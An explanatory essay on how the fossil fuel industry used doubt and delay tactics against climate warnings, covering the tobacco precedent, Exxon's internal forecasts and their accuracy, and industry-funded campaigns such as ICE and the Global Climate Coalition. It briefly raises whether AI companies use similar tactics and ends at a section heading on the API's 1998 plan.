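# How the Fossil Fuel Industry Used Doubt and Delay Against Climate Warnings, and Whether AI Companies Do the Same

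## What are doubt and delay, and how are they studied?

Doubt and delay are two ways an industry can resist rules that would cost it money. Companies spread doubt by disputing the evidence that their product does harm. When they argue for delay, they accept that evidence but dispute how fast anyone should act, who should go first and who should pay. Historians and social scientists have studied both tactics at length in the fossil fuel industry, which has used them against warnings about global warming for decades.

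Critics now make a related charge against the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, whose own leaders have warned that the technology could wipe out humanity. But Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI executives have reversed the older method by talking up a speculative catastrophe to draw attention away from harms that people can already document.

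### Carbon and the value of assets

Coal, oil and gas consist mostly of carbon and hydrogen. When they burn, the carbon combines with oxygen to form carbon dioxide, which lets sunlight through to the ground but absorbs part of the heat the ground gives off. This warms the surface and the lower air. Much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so each year's emissions add to what is already there. Its concentration rose from around 280 parts per million before industrialisation to more than 410 in 2018, according to Wright and Nyberg's *The Mobilisation of Extractivism*. To stop the warming, countries have to bring net emissions close to zero, which means leaving much of the known coal, oil and gas in the ground.

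An oil company's value rests largely on reserves it expects to sell, and a power company's on stations it has paid for and expects to run for decades. A rule that forbids the sale or closes the station early leaves the owner with a stranded asset, property that loses its value before it has earned back its cost. Building on this point, the political scientists Colgan, Green and Hale describe climate politics in *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* as a contest between owners of assets that speed up warming, such as fossil fuel plants, and owners of assets that warming threatens, such as coastal property. On their theory, we should expect the owners of oil fields to resist such rules even if none of them is dishonest.

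Producers such as ExxonMobil, Shell and the coal company Peabody Energy are only some of the actors. Trade associations, which lobby and advertise for many companies in one industry, often speak for them; the American Petroleum Institute is the best known. Electric utilities, carmakers, airlines and agribusiness also have their own interests to protect. Think tanks, which are policy research groups funded mainly by donations, supply reports and commentators, and public relations and advertising firms design the campaigns. More than 100 scholars surveyed all these groups in *Climate Obstruction* (2025), a book from the Climate Social Science Network. One chapter, *How Coal, Utilities, and Transportation Impede Climate Action*, stresses that industries and regions differ in important ways, so evidence against an oil company is not evidence against an airline.

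### Five terms

Suppose a parliament is debating a law to close every coal-fired power station by 2035. The owner of the stations is the incumbent, meaning the established company or industry whose current business would suffer under a proposed rule. The sentences in the table are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Costly restraint | A binding limit that makes a company or country give up profit, output or speed, as opposed to a pledge or a disclosure | "No operator may burn coal to generate electricity after 31 December 2035." |
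| Denial | Rejecting that warming is happening, that people cause it or that it does harm | "The climate has always changed, and power stations have nothing to do with it." |
| Doubt campaign | An organised and funded effort to make settled or well-supported findings look too uncertain to act on | "Scientists remain divided, so parliament should pay for more research before it closes anything." (An advertisement from a committee that the station owners finance.) |
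| Delay argument | An argument that accepts the danger but justifies doing little, doing it later or leaving it to others | "Warming is real and serious, but if we close our stations first, the jobs will simply move abroad." |
| Risk framing | Presenting a danger as a matter of probability and severity to be managed, not as an established fact or a moral wrong | "Our board rates climate change as a medium-term risk and reviews it every year." |

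Denial is a position that anyone can hold without money or organization, whereas a doubt campaign needs both. The campaign's messages may contain no false statements, because scientists nearly always disagree about something. Readers would need to find out who paid for the advertisement in the table, and why, to tell whether it belonged to a campaign.

Risk framing is even harder to judge from wording alone, because insurers, regulators and climate scientists use the same language. The European Environment Agency expects industry groups to describe risks in ways that play down the harm and make regulation less likely, but this is only a tendency, so each case needs checking.

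The term "delay argument" follows Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues (2020), who sorted a dozen such arguments into four groups in *Discourses of climate delay*. They concede that these arguments often hold partial truths and that people may offer them in good faith. For example, climate policy may indeed send jobs abroad, but this becomes a delay argument when the speaker concludes that little or nothing should be done, instead of asking for a border tax or help for the workers. Such arguments now matter more than denial. Mongabay India's *Obstruction tactics delay climate action says global assessment* (2025) summarizes a scholarly survey of 49 countries, which found that fewer people openly deny warming and that most of those who obstruct policy cast doubt on the severity of warming or on the proposed remedies.

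### The tobacco precedent

Most writers on climate doubt treat the cigarette companies as the model. By 1953 published studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and in mid-December of that year the heads of the largest American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. (Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* dates the meeting to the 14th, PBS's *A Council of War* to the 15th.) Hill & Knowlton, a leading public relations firm, also attended. According to Brandt's *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century* (2007), the firm already had clients in steel, oil and aircraft.

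*Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts that the firm's head, John Hill, persuaded the executives that they would do better to fund science than to shun it. His advice shaped the next four decades. The executives set up a Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which Hill & Knowlton ran, and on 4 January 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in 448 newspapers. In it they declared their products safe and promised to pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health". They also agreed that no company would advertise its cigarettes as less dangerous than a rival's, because that would have conceded the danger.

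The companies kept to this "open question" position for more than forty years. A senior Philip Morris executive later said its purpose was to give smokers "a psychological crutch", a phrase from the trial court's findings that the Department of Justice quoted in *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, a brief from the 2009 Supreme Court term. According to the brief, the companies had already identified many carcinogens in cigarette smoke when they published the Frank Statement.

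The science was not yet settled in 1954, though. Kessler (2006), the trial judge in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, found that the evidence grew between 1953 and 1964 but that scientists reached no consensus until the Surgeon General's report of 1964. A call for more research in the 1950s was therefore reasonable on its face. Kessler condemned the companies for publicly denying a link that their own documents acknowledged. This distinction matters for any danger on which experts still disagree, because honest and deceitful companies can describe it in nearly the same words.

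In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians of science Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway traced the method through later disputes over acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming, where opponents of regulation kept a controversy going long after scientists had reached a consensus. Some people took part in several of the disputes. The physicist Fred Singer founded a group in 1990 that disputed mainstream findings on second-hand smoke, ozone and climate. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, chaired its board and had earlier helped found the George C. Marshall Institute, another centre of climate scepticism.

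Shared people and methods are good evidence of a connection, but weaker evidence that oil executives copied a tobacco plan, because the plan was not new in 1953. Oil companies had defended leaded petrol in similar ways from the 1920s. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* reports that the sugar industry formed a research foundation in 1943, and that the tobacco committee hired the foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett, in 1954. Industries facing the same threat may well respond in the same way without copying one another.

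### Four kinds of evidence

Internal documents (memos, research reports, minutes, strategy papers) are the best evidence of what people inside a company believed, and sometimes of what they wanted. Research on the tobacco industry changed when scholars began publishing work based on such documents in 1995. One plan, drawn up in 1989 for a large British-based company, showed that tobacco firms knew their voluntary marketing codes did not work. According to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, they promoted the codes anyway to head off mandatory rules and keep their access to governments. Outsiders could not have shown what the firms knew or intended from the codes alone.

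But researchers see only the papers that were leaked or that a court or settlement forced companies to release. Tobacco scholars got much of their archive through the Master Settlement Agreement between the companies and the American states. *From the tobacco industry's uses of science for public relations purposes* notes that the agreement mandated the release of some documents. Where nothing similar has happened, the absence of damaging documents may mean that a company behaved well or only that its files are still closed. A memo by one worried scientist also doesn't show what the board thought.

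Content analysis is the systematic sorting of public statements, such as advertisements, speeches and testimony, into categories under fixed rules. If the sample is large and the sorting consistent, a researcher can say how often a company made a given argument and when its arguments changed. Lamb and colleagues instead catalogued arguments without measuring how common each one is. They began with a list drawn from their own expertise and refined it against testimony to the Massachusetts legislature from 2013 to 2018 and news coverage in four countries. They rightly decline to attribute motives, since a lobbyist acting for a client and a miner worried about his income may say the same thing about lost jobs. Yet they also write of protecting the public from the arguments' "intended effects", although their method cannot establish intent.

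Tracing money can show who funds whom. In *Obstructing action*, Brulle, Hall and colleagues (2021) examined 128 American organisations that they classed as part of a movement against climate action. These groups took in $9.77 billion between 2003 and 2018, of which the researchers could trace $2.65 billion to grants from 3,787 foundations. They could not identify the sources of 74 per cent of all contributions. Because the data cover foundation grants, any money a company gave directly falls into the unidentified part.

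A grant to a think tank with views on taxes, schools and defence does not count as spending on climate either. To estimate the climate share, Brulle and colleagues collected more than 615,000 documents from the groups' websites, used software to work out what fraction of each group's documents dealt mainly with climate or energy, and multiplied the group's yearly spending by that fraction. That gave about $36 million a year, against $616 million a year in contributions for all purposes. The estimate is rough, because lobbyists cost much more than web pages, but it is useful for correcting a misreading of an earlier figure. Brulle's *Institutionalizing delay* had put the combined income of 91 such groups at just over $900 million a year, and treating that as the budget of climate denial probably overstates it by a factor of more than twenty.

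Court records combine the other kinds of evidence. A judge can also order a company to hand over files, and each side can challenge the other's witnesses. The tobacco trial lasted nine months, with 84 live witnesses and almost 14,000 exhibits. Kessler made more than 4,000 findings of fact and found fraud in most but not all of the areas the government had alleged. *Legal and state efforts to address climate obstruction* (Nosek, Setzer and colleagues, 2025) surveys the climate lawsuits and government investigations so far. Readers of such records need to distinguish a plaintiff's allegations from a judge's findings, because a complaint gives only one side's account and many suits end before anyone tests it.

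Even a court's finding settles only the legal question. In *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2009), the D.C. Circuit upheld most of Kessler's judgment and explained that the fraud statutes punish a scheme whether or not it succeeds. The government had to show that the companies meant to deceive on a matter a reasonable smoker would care about, but not that any smoker believed them.

### What a company knew, what it said and what it did to policy

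Accusations against an industry often run three questions together, and the answers can come apart.

Whether a company knew something depends on whose knowledge counts as the company's. A research department may hold a result that the chief executive has never seen. The D.C. Circuit looked to the state of mind of the officers who made, ordered or approved a statement, and allowed a court to infer it from circumstances, such as years of in-house research that all supported the same conclusion. The judges doubted that a company's intent could be established by combining what different employees knew, but they did not need to decide the question. Knowledge also varies in certainty. ExxonMobil's projections of future warming, for instance, were forecasts when its scientists made them, however accurate they proved.

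A company's statements are the easiest of the three to establish because they are public. It is harder to judge whether they misled people. American fraud law covers half-truths, so a company can deceive with accurate statements if it deliberately leaves out facts that would change their meaning. But without evidence of what its officers knew, a false statement may just be a mistake.

A company's effect on policy is the hardest thing to establish, and a company can influence policy without deceiving anyone. It can describe the science correctly in its annual report while its trade association works to defeat a carbon tax. American law protects attempts to persuade legislators unless they rest on deliberate falsehood, so a fraud trial may reveal little about the conduct that affects legislation most. Proving influence also requires knowing what would have happened without it, which no archive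 records. The Climate Social Science Network presents its survey with the claim that climate policy "has been sabotaged". Colgan and colleagues call obstruction by asset owners a large barrier, and they contrast this account with the more common scholarly explanation that each country gains by letting the others cut emissions first. If that older explanation accounts for most of the delay, policy would have been slow even if oil companies had been candid. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare similar measures that met heavy and light opposition. Good pairs are scarce because companies have most reason to fight the measures that look likely to pass and to hurt their business.

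## What did fossil fuel companies know about warming, and when?

Scientists began warning the American oil industry about carbon dioxide in the 1950s, and by the early 1980s Exxon's own researchers were forecasting how much the planet would warm. Much of the evidence comes from company papers that became public after September 2015, when the journalists Banerjee, Song and Hasemyer (2015) began publishing an investigation of Exxon. The papers are useful mainly as evidence of who received the science and when, and they contain less secret science than their fame suggests.

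### Warnings to the American industry, 1954 to 1968

In a 1954 research proposal on carbon isotopes, geologists at the California Institute of Technology told the American Petroleum Institute (API) that fossil fuels were probably adding carbon dioxide to the air (Franta 2018, *Early oil industry knowledge of CO2 and global warming*). Scientists at Humble Oil, later part of Exxon, looked for traces of fossil carbon in the wood of growing trees and published a paper in a geophysics journal in 1957.

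The first known warning to a room of executives came on 4 November 1959, when the API and Columbia University's business school held a symposium for the oil industry's centenary. Franta's *On its hundredth birthday in 1959, Edward Teller warned the oil industry* reports that the audience of more than 300 also included officials, economists and historians. The physicist Edward Teller, who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb, told them that a 10 per cent rise in carbon dioxide would be enough to melt the ice cap and submerge New York. Asked to sum up the danger, he guessed that carbon dioxide would be 16 per cent above normal by 1990. He said the planet might warm by one, two or five degrees Fahrenheit.

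Teller described the mechanism correctly but greatly overestimated its scale. Carbon dioxide is now more than 45 per cent above its pre-industrial level, and New York is not under water. In the same talk, he proposed what Appell (2018), in *Edward Teller's 1959 Warning about Global Warming*, calls "wild applications for nuclear bombs", which gave his listeners some reason to discount the rest. Nobody recorded how they reacted. The proceedings came out as a book in 1960.

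In 1965 Frank Ikard, president of the American Petroleum Institute (API), told its annual meeting that by 2000 carbon dioxide from coal, oil and gas would so alter the earth's heat balance "as possibly to cause marked changes in climate". He was summarising a report that President Johnson's scientific advisers had published a few days earlier. Benjamin Franta found the speech in a Wyoming archive and quotes it in *What Big Oil knew about climate change, in its own words*, published in The Conversation.

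In 1968 the API received a fuller account from Elmer Robinson and R. C. Robbins of the Stanford Research Institute, the API's main consultant on air pollution. They wrote mostly about smog and soot, but they called carbon dioxide the only air pollutant that long research had proved to be globally important, and they found it ironic that so few people worried about it. They thought significant temperature changes were almost certain by 2000, though in a supplement they wrote only that changes "could be expected". They also admitted that dust and soot might cool the planet enough to cancel the warming, and that nobody could estimate the temperature rise accurately without better models.

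Robinson and Robbins had done no climate research of their own. Inside Climate News' *CO2's Role in Global Warming Has Been on the Oil Industry's Radar* traces most of their section to a chapter that Roger Revelle, Charles Keeling and three other scientists wrote for the 1965 White House report. The 1968 report therefore shows that consultants passed a public finding on to the industry's trade association and added a frank opinion. Robinson was more guarded in public, telling the World Petroleum Congress in Moscow in 1971 that it did not seem justified to conclude simply that the air would become significantly warmer.

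### Exxon's scientists and managers, 1977 to 1982

In July 1977 James Black, a scientific adviser at Exxon's research company, briefed the Exxon Corporation Management Committee, a group of top executives, with slides but no written text. He gave an updated version to another company audience in May 1978, then dictated it for people who had missed the first talk and wanted something to read. On 6 June he sent the text to Frank Turpin, a vice-president of the research company, with copies to eight colleagues.

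*The Greenhouse Effect* (Black, 1978) reported general scientific agreement that burning fossil fuels was the most likely way people were influencing the climate. Under a fuel scenario close to the one Exxon's planners used, carbon dioxide would reach twice its 1850 level in about a century. A doubling would warm the earth by 1 to 3 °C on average and the poles by about 10 °C. Black wrote that people had five to ten years before "hard decisions regarding changes in energy strategies might become critical".

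Black was equally clear about what scientists did not know. Some biologists believed that clearing forests had released at least as much carbon dioxide as burning fossil fuels. Climate models represented clouds and oceans crudely, and carbon dioxide had not yet risen enough for its effect to be distinguishable from natural variation. But he warned that better knowledge might make the predictions more severe.

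Writers often quote the 1978 text as if Black had spoken it in 1977. Banerjee and colleagues open their account of the executives' meeting with a sentence he dictated the following year. The difference matters most for the five-to-ten-year window, which Black attributed to an international workshop held in Austria in February 1978, seven months after he addressed the committee. The same working group called it premature to limit the use of fossil fuels, although it advised against encouraging their use. Every item in Black's bibliography was a published paper or a report from a public body, and he told his audience that he had also talked to leading researchers.

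Exxon began its own climate research in 1978. Garvey (2019), a chemical engineer hired that July to help with the project, told Congress that Exxon was concerned enough about climate change to commit to a significant effort. Inside Climate News found in internal documents that managers also hoped the work would give the company a say when governments moved to limit emissions.

Exxon's internal forecasts soon became more pointed. In October 1979, staff at Exxon's research company expected "dramatic climate change" within 75 years if fossil fuel use continued as before, according to Drilled's *1979 Exxon Memo About Controlling Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide*. The following year, John Laurmann of Stanford University told the API's CO2 and Climate Task Force, a private committee with members from many of the large oil companies, that warming would be barely noticeable by 2005 but have "globally catastrophic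 effects" by the 2060s. In 1981, Roger Cohen, an Exxon manager, warned colleagues that the company's long-term plans could have catastrophic effects for a substantial fraction of humanity.

In September 1982, however, Cohen wrote to Exxon's headquarters that the well-documented rise in carbon dioxide had not yet measurably changed the climate (Cohen, 1982). This is compatible with his earlier statement, because he expected the danger based on physics and models, before anyone could see it in the temperature record.

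Two months later M. B. Glaser, who managed environmental affairs programmes at the research company, sent Exxon's managers a primer on the greenhouse effect. Climate Files' *1982 Memo to Exxon Management about CO2 Greenhouse Effect* summarises the primer's estimate that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the earth by 1.3 to 3.1 °C. According to the primer, there was "considerable uncertainty" about how warming would affect society and no unambiguous evidence that it had begun, but scientists might detect it by 1995, or by 2020 if the models overestimated the warming. Preventing it would require burning less fossil fuel, and the effects might not be reversible.

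In his covering letter to *CO2 "Greenhouse" Effect*, Glaser (1982) wrote that the material had received "wide circulation to Exxon management". This is better evidence of what the company knew than a lone scientist's memo would be. Critics often quote his instruction not to distribute the document outside Exxon, but they less often mention the sentence before it, in which he allowed staff to use the material as a basis for discussing the issue with outsiders.

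### Total, Shell and other industries

The earliest evidence at the French company Total is a 1971 article in the magazine *Total Information*. In it, the climate academic François Durand-Dastès predicted that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 400 parts per million around 2010, which it did in 2015. He expected warming of 1 to 1.5 °C and thought that at least part of the polar ice might melt, with consequences he called catastrophic.

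Bonneuil, Choquet and Franta (2021), in *Early warnings and emerging accountability*, treat the article in Total's magazine as direct proof that the company was aware of climate science. Total printed about 6,000 copies of the issue, and its chief executive signed the foreword. But an outsider's article in a magazine that anyone could read at the French National Library is weak evidence of what the directors believed. Bonneuil and colleagues found no further mention of climate change in the magazines of Total or its rival Elf until after 1988, and they leave open whether managers discussed it privately in the 1970s.

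There is stronger evidence about Elf, which Total absorbed in 1999. Bernard Tramier, its environmental director, told the researchers that he first understood how serious warming was at an industry meeting in Houston in 1984, where Exxon's staff briefed the other companies. He was recalling this 36 years later, but his report to Elf's executive committee in early 1986 supports his account. He wrote that all models predicted warming, although the amount was still undetermined. He added that the oil industry would have to prepare to defend itself because people were already proposing to tax fossil fuels. The committee's minutes for 4 March 1986 mention the subject.

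Shell was commissioning reports on the greenhouse effect by 1981, according to Climate Files' *1988 Shell Confidential Report "The Greenhouse Effect"*. An internal working group completed a study in 1986, which Shell issued as a confidential report for its Environmental Conservation Committee in May 1988. In Shell (1988), the working group attributed the rise in carbon dioxide mainly to fossil fuels and deforestation. It expected the concentration to double between 2050 and 2075, warming the earth by 1.3 to 3.3 °C, and other gases to add to that warming.

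Shell's researchers attributed 4 per cent of the world's carbon emissions in 1984 to the oil, gas and coal the company produced, according to Scientific American's *Shell Grappled with Climate Change 20 Years Ago, Documents Show*. A Shell spokesman would not confirm or deny that the documents were authentic. Shell shared the general warning with the public in a 1991 film, *Climate of Concern*, which said that many people thought it "irresponsible" to wait for final proof. ThinkProgress' *Confidential Shell document shows oil giant knew about climate impacts* notes that a later version of the report played down the science.

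Much less evidence is available on other industries. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes report that the coal industry was aware of global warming by the 1960s at the latest, and electric utilities, General Motors and Ford by the 1970s. These dates come from journalists and the Energy and Policy Institute, a group critical of the utilities. The paper tests only ExxonMobil's forecasts, partly because no other company has as many on public record.

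### How accurate were Exxon's forecasts?

The three researchers published their study in *Science* in January 2023. They searched 32 internal documents from 1977 to 2002 and 72 peer-reviewed papers that company scientists wrote or co-wrote between 1982 and 2014. Seven memos and five papers contained a total of 16 projections of future temperature. Company scientists had built or run the models behind twelve of the projections, nearly always with academic co-authors, and had taken the other four from outside work. The researchers digitized the old graphs and compared each projection with measured temperatures from its publication until 2019, or until the projection ended.

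The researchers counted a projection as consistent with the measurements if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the projected and measured trends included zero. Ten of the 16 projections (63 per cent) passed. Some of the 16 were high and low versions of the same forecast, so the researchers also counted each set once, and 10 of 12 (83 per cent) passed. A forecast with wide error bars passes this test more easily than a precise one. The projections by the company's scientists averaged 0.20 ± 0.04 °C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19 ± 0.03 °C for 18 academic and government projections published between 1970 and 2007.

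A second test, the skill score, measures how much better a projection did than a forecast of no change at all:

skill = 1 − (typical error of the projection ÷ typical error of the no-change forecast)

The typical error is the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared yearly error. Suppose the world warmed by 0.19 °C per decade and a scientist had projected 0.25. If both lines are straight and start from the same point, each forecast's typical error is proportional to the gap between its slope and the observed one. The projection is off by 0.06 and the no-change forecast by 0.19, so the skill is 1 − 0.06/0.19, or about 68 per cent. A perfect projection scores 100 per cent, and one that does worse than assuming no warming scores below zero. The standard is not very strict, since any projection between about 0.10 and 0.28 °C per decade would score more than 50 per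 cent in this example.

Both tests can mislead, because a climate forecast combines a guess about emissions with a calculation of how the planet responds. A scientist may understand the atmosphere well and still overestimate how much coal people will burn. To separate the two, Supran and colleagues also compared the implied transient climate response. This is the warming that a forecast implies for each doubling of carbon dioxide while the planet is still heating up:

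implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

Forcing is the rate at which extra energy is trapped, in watts per square metre. For carbon dioxide, it is about 5.35 times the natural logarithm of the new concentration divided by the old one, or 3.7 for a doubling. If a scientist forecasts that carbon dioxide will rise from 340 to 440 parts per million and the earth will warm by 0.90 °C, but the concentration reaches only 410 and the earth warms by 0.65 °C, the warming forecast is almost 40 per cent too high. The error comes from misjudging emissions, and the physics is right. Forcing was 1.38 in the forecast and 1.00 in reality, so both imply 2.4 °C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide.

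The 16 projections include examples of both kinds of error. The table gives skill scores for a few of them, including two from a 1985 study by Exxon's Brian Flannery and the academic Martin Hoffert.

| Projection | Skill, temperature over time | Skill, implied response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black, 1977 | −22% | −49% |
| Exxon's 1982 primer | 82% | 37% |
| Hoffert and Flannery, 1985, high emissions | 28% | 92% |
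| Hoffert and Flannery, 1985, central | 99% | 89% |
| Average of all 16 | 67% | 67% |
| Average of the 12 from company models | 72% | 75% |
| Average of 18 academic and government projections | 69% | 69% |

(The published table omits the minus sign from Black's first score, but the interval beside it, −55 to −4, and the stated average both require one.)

Hoffert and Flannery's high-emissions projection matched observed temperatures poorly because its emissions assumptions were wrong, but it did well once researchers corrected for them. The primer's projection did better before the correction than after it, which suggests that some of its errors had cancelled out. Black's graph, which he took from outside research, forecast far too much warming. It was the least accurate of the 16 projections, although journalists have made his briefing the most famous document in the archive.

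Company scientists also estimated when human-caused warming would become detectable against natural variation. The median date across ten internal reports and one paper, all from 1979 to 1985, was 2000, give or take five years. In 1995, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, declared that it had detected a human effect. Between 1982 and 2005, company scientists also estimated how much carbon people could still emit without passing 2 °C of warming or a roughly equivalent concentration. Converted to the period from 2015 to 2100, their estimates ranged from 251 to 716 billion tonnes. This wide range includes the recent estimate of 442 to 651 billion.

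### What "Exxon knew" can mean

Campaigners sum up this history with the slogan "Exxon knew". The slogan is well supported if it means that senior managers had been told, by 1982 at the latest, that burning their product would probably warm the planet by a few degrees and that preventing this meant burning less. The 2023 study also found that the company's scientists understood the problem about as well as academic and government scientists did.

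The climate science that Exxon knew was largely public, so the slogan is much harder to defend if it suggests that the company knew something the public could not. Lyndon Johnson told Congress in 1965 that fossil fuels were changing the atmosphere, and the *New York Times* and *Time* had already written about rising carbon dioxide. In 1979 a US scientific panel under Jule Charney estimated that a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the earth by about 3 °C, close to what Exxon's staff wrote two years later. Hoffert and Flannery published their 1985 projections in a volume from the US Department of Energy. Exxon did keep its planning documents and its managers' opinions private. But the fact that the science was public doesn't excuse a company that later disputes it in public, since its managers can hardly claim they were unaware of it.

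No one at Exxon in 1982 knew that warming was under way. The company had a forecast whose highest figure was more than twice its lowest. In a reply reported by Inside Climate News, ExxonMobil says its researchers still had major questions to settle in those years and saw a need for further work. That is accurate for 1982, when calling for more research was reasonable. It becomes a weaker defence with each year after 1995, and in 2013 the company's chief executives were still stressing uncertainty about the causes of warming.

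Supran and colleagues answer that the company's scientists never suggested that human-caused warming would not occur or would be impossible to tell from natural change. They also argue that those scientists did not particularly emphasise uncertainty, and put it at ±21 per cent, against ±16 per cent for independent researchers. But the ±21 per cent measures the uncertainty in the average of 16 projections, not how unsure any author was. The range in the 1982 primer is about 40 per cent either side of its midpoint. Even the bottom of that range is well above zero, so their first point still holds.

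In the Potsdam Institute's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023), Supran called the study "the nail-in-the-coffin" of ExxonMobil's claim that it has been falsely accused. He and his co-authors are not neutral observers, and they disclose this. Supran and Oreskes have supported campaigns to persuade institutions to sell their fossil fuel shares, and have advised lawyers and co-written court briefs in climate cases without pay. Oreskes was also once a paid consultant to Sher Edling, a law firm that has sued ExxonMobil, though she and her co-authors state that the firm had no part in the study. The Rockefeller Family Fund supported Supran's work. These ties are a reason to check the authors' judgements about deceit against other evidence. They matter less for the trends and skill scores, because the data and code are public and anyone, including ExxonMobil, can rerun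 the calculations.

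## How was public doubt about climate science organised and paid for?

In 1988, as governments began to discuss limits on carbon dioxide, Exxon staff proposed in a strategy memo that the company "emphasize the uncertainty" in climate science. The phrase appears in a 2020 addendum to Supran and Oreskes' *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (2017). Over the next two decades, oil, coal and power companies spread this message, sometimes under their own names but more often through other organisations.

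The money came from companies and private foundations. Companies paid dues to trade associations, which ran campaigns themselves or set up front groups, whose names conceal who finances them. Companies and foundations gave grants to think tanks, which published reports and held conferences. In 1991, for example, the libertarian Cato Institute held a conference called "Global Environmental Crises: Science or Politics?" ahead of the following year's United Nations summit in Rio de Janeiro.

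Front groups and think tanks needed scientists, and the same few appeared repeatedly. Robert Balling, a climatologist at Arizona State University, sat on a coal-funded advisory panel in 1991. Two years later Mobil quoted him in an advertorial (a paid advertisement laid out like an opinion article) headed "Apocalypse no", alongside Fred Singer, the physicist who had also disputed the findings on second-hand smoke. Some funders paid for research directly. ExxonMobil, the API and a Koch foundation funded a 2005 article disputing carbon dioxide's role in Arctic warming and a 2007 article calling fears for the polar bear premature.

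Reporters were the last link in this chain. Their professional habit was to quote each side of a dispute, and they could now easily find someone to quote on each side.

### A trial campaign in three small cities

The Information Council for the Environment (ICE) left unusually detailed papers, which the environmental group Ozone Action published in 1996 as *Distorting the Debate*. The group's covering summary lists ICE's leading strategy as "Reposition global warming as theory (not fact)". According to DeSmog's *Information Council for the Environment (ICE)*, ICE's backers included the utility Southern Company, the Edison Electric Institute, which is the utilities' trade association, and the Western Fuels Association, which supplied coal to power companies.

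The planners wanted to show that advertising could change what a selected population thought about "the validity of global warming", and then to repeat the campaign nationally. They looked for small media markets with cheap advertising, electricity that came mostly from coal, and a local member on one of two powerful House of Representatives committees. Fargo, North Dakota, qualified partly because its representative, Byron Dorgan, sat on the committee that writes tax law.

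The planners budgeted $510,000, which matches the sum of their estimates for Chattanooga, Flagstaff and Fargo. This included $147,000 for newspaper space and radio time and $129,000 for opinion research. Five utilities were to share the cost equally. For a national campaign, the planners suggested charging each utility according to how much electricity it generated from coal, which would have made companies with more to lose pay more.

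Pollsters found that the public knew little about global warming. Just over a quarter of respondents described it as destruction of the ozone layer, which is a different problem, and only 6 per cent mentioned the greenhouse effect. When asked what the government should do, 36 per cent wanted it to fund more research, 30 per cent supported legislation and 24 per cent favoured some laws but no costly programmes.

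The pollsters also asked people whom they would believe. Respondents trusted technical experts most and activists almost as much, but had less trust in industry sources such as the coal industry and the local electric company. When the pollsters tested names for the campaign, people took "Information Council for the Environment" for a technical body, but thought "Informed Citizens for the Environment" sounded partly like an activist group. The pollsters recommended an "approachable" technical expert as spokesman. These findings explain why a power company would pay a scientist to speak on its behalf.

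The advertisements ran in May and June 1991 in Flagstaff, Fargo and Bowling Green, Kentucky, which had replaced Chattanooga. The organisers expected to reach 97 per cent of adults aged 25 to 54, an average of 35 times each. In Fargo's newspaper, they asked why Minneapolis was getting colder if the earth was getting warmer, and in Bowling Green's they asked the same about Kentucky. According to a sheet in the ICE files, which also lists three Minnesota experts, 1990 had been Minneapolis's fourth-warmest year and temperatures there had been rising since 1867. The sheet is unsigned and undated, so it does not prove that the organisers knew this before they placed the advertisement.

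Another advertisement, reproduced in Beatie Wolfe's *Who told you the earth was warming?*, compared the warnings to Chicken Little's panic that the sky was falling. It called the evidence of warming "weak" and the proof that carbon dioxide was the main cause "non-existent". In 1991 the claim about carbon dioxide was easier to defend than the claim about warming, because the IPCC had concluded in 1990 that the world was warming but did not attribute the warming to people until 1995.

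Journalists obtained the campaign's papers that summer, and it never expanded nationwide. ICE is therefore good evidence of how utilities and their advisers planned to create doubt, but not of what Americans came to believe.

### The Global Climate Coalition

The Global Climate Coalition was larger and lasted from 1989 to 2002. Its members came from the car, power, manufacturing, oil and mining industries. Climate Files' *ICE Campaign 1991* cites a trade newsletter's count of 54 members in 1991, 31 of them at board level. *Advocating Inaction* (2022), a history of the coalition by the sociologist Robert Brulle, describes how it contested climate science, commissioned economic studies, ran public relations campaigns and lobbied politicians. The coalition's best-known advertising campaign, in 1997, opposed the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty that set binding emission limits for rich countries.

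In the early 1990s, the coalition told journalists and politicians that scientists did not understand the role of greenhouse gases well. But in late 1995 its own technical advisers produced a draft "Primer on Climate Change Science", written by Lenny Bernstein of Mobil, which called the scientific basis of the greenhouse effect well established. The advisers also reviewed the theories of the best-known sceptics and concluded that these "do not offer convincing arguments against the conventional model" of warming caused by emissions.

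The primer became public when the coalition had to hand over files in lawsuits that carmakers and dealers had brought against Vermont and California over vehicle emission rules. Andrew Revkin's *Industry Ignored Its Scientists on Climate* (*New York Times*, 2009) reports that the coalition's operating committee had asked the advisers to leave out the section rebutting the sceptics. William O'Keefe, who had led the coalition and was also a senior API executive, told Revkin that the coalition's leaders had not known of a gap between the advisers' views and the public campaign.

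This evidence is stronger than anything in the ICE files because it shows one organisation holding a view in private and withholding it from the public. The advisers rejected the argument that carbon dioxide might not matter, but they still considered the size and timing of future warming uncertain, so they had not privately conceded the case for cutting emissions.

The coalition also attacked individual scientists. In 1996 it accused Ben Santer, lead author of the IPCC chapter that had found a human influence on the climate, of improperly removing expressions of doubt after other scientists had approved the text. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, repeated the charge in the *Wall Street Journal*. Santer answered that he had revised the chapter in response to reviewers' comments, as the panel's rules required, and the panel's leaders supported him. In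 *Merchants of Doubt*, Oreskes and Conway describe the episode as a deliberate attack on the panel's credibility.

### The petroleum institute's 1998 plan

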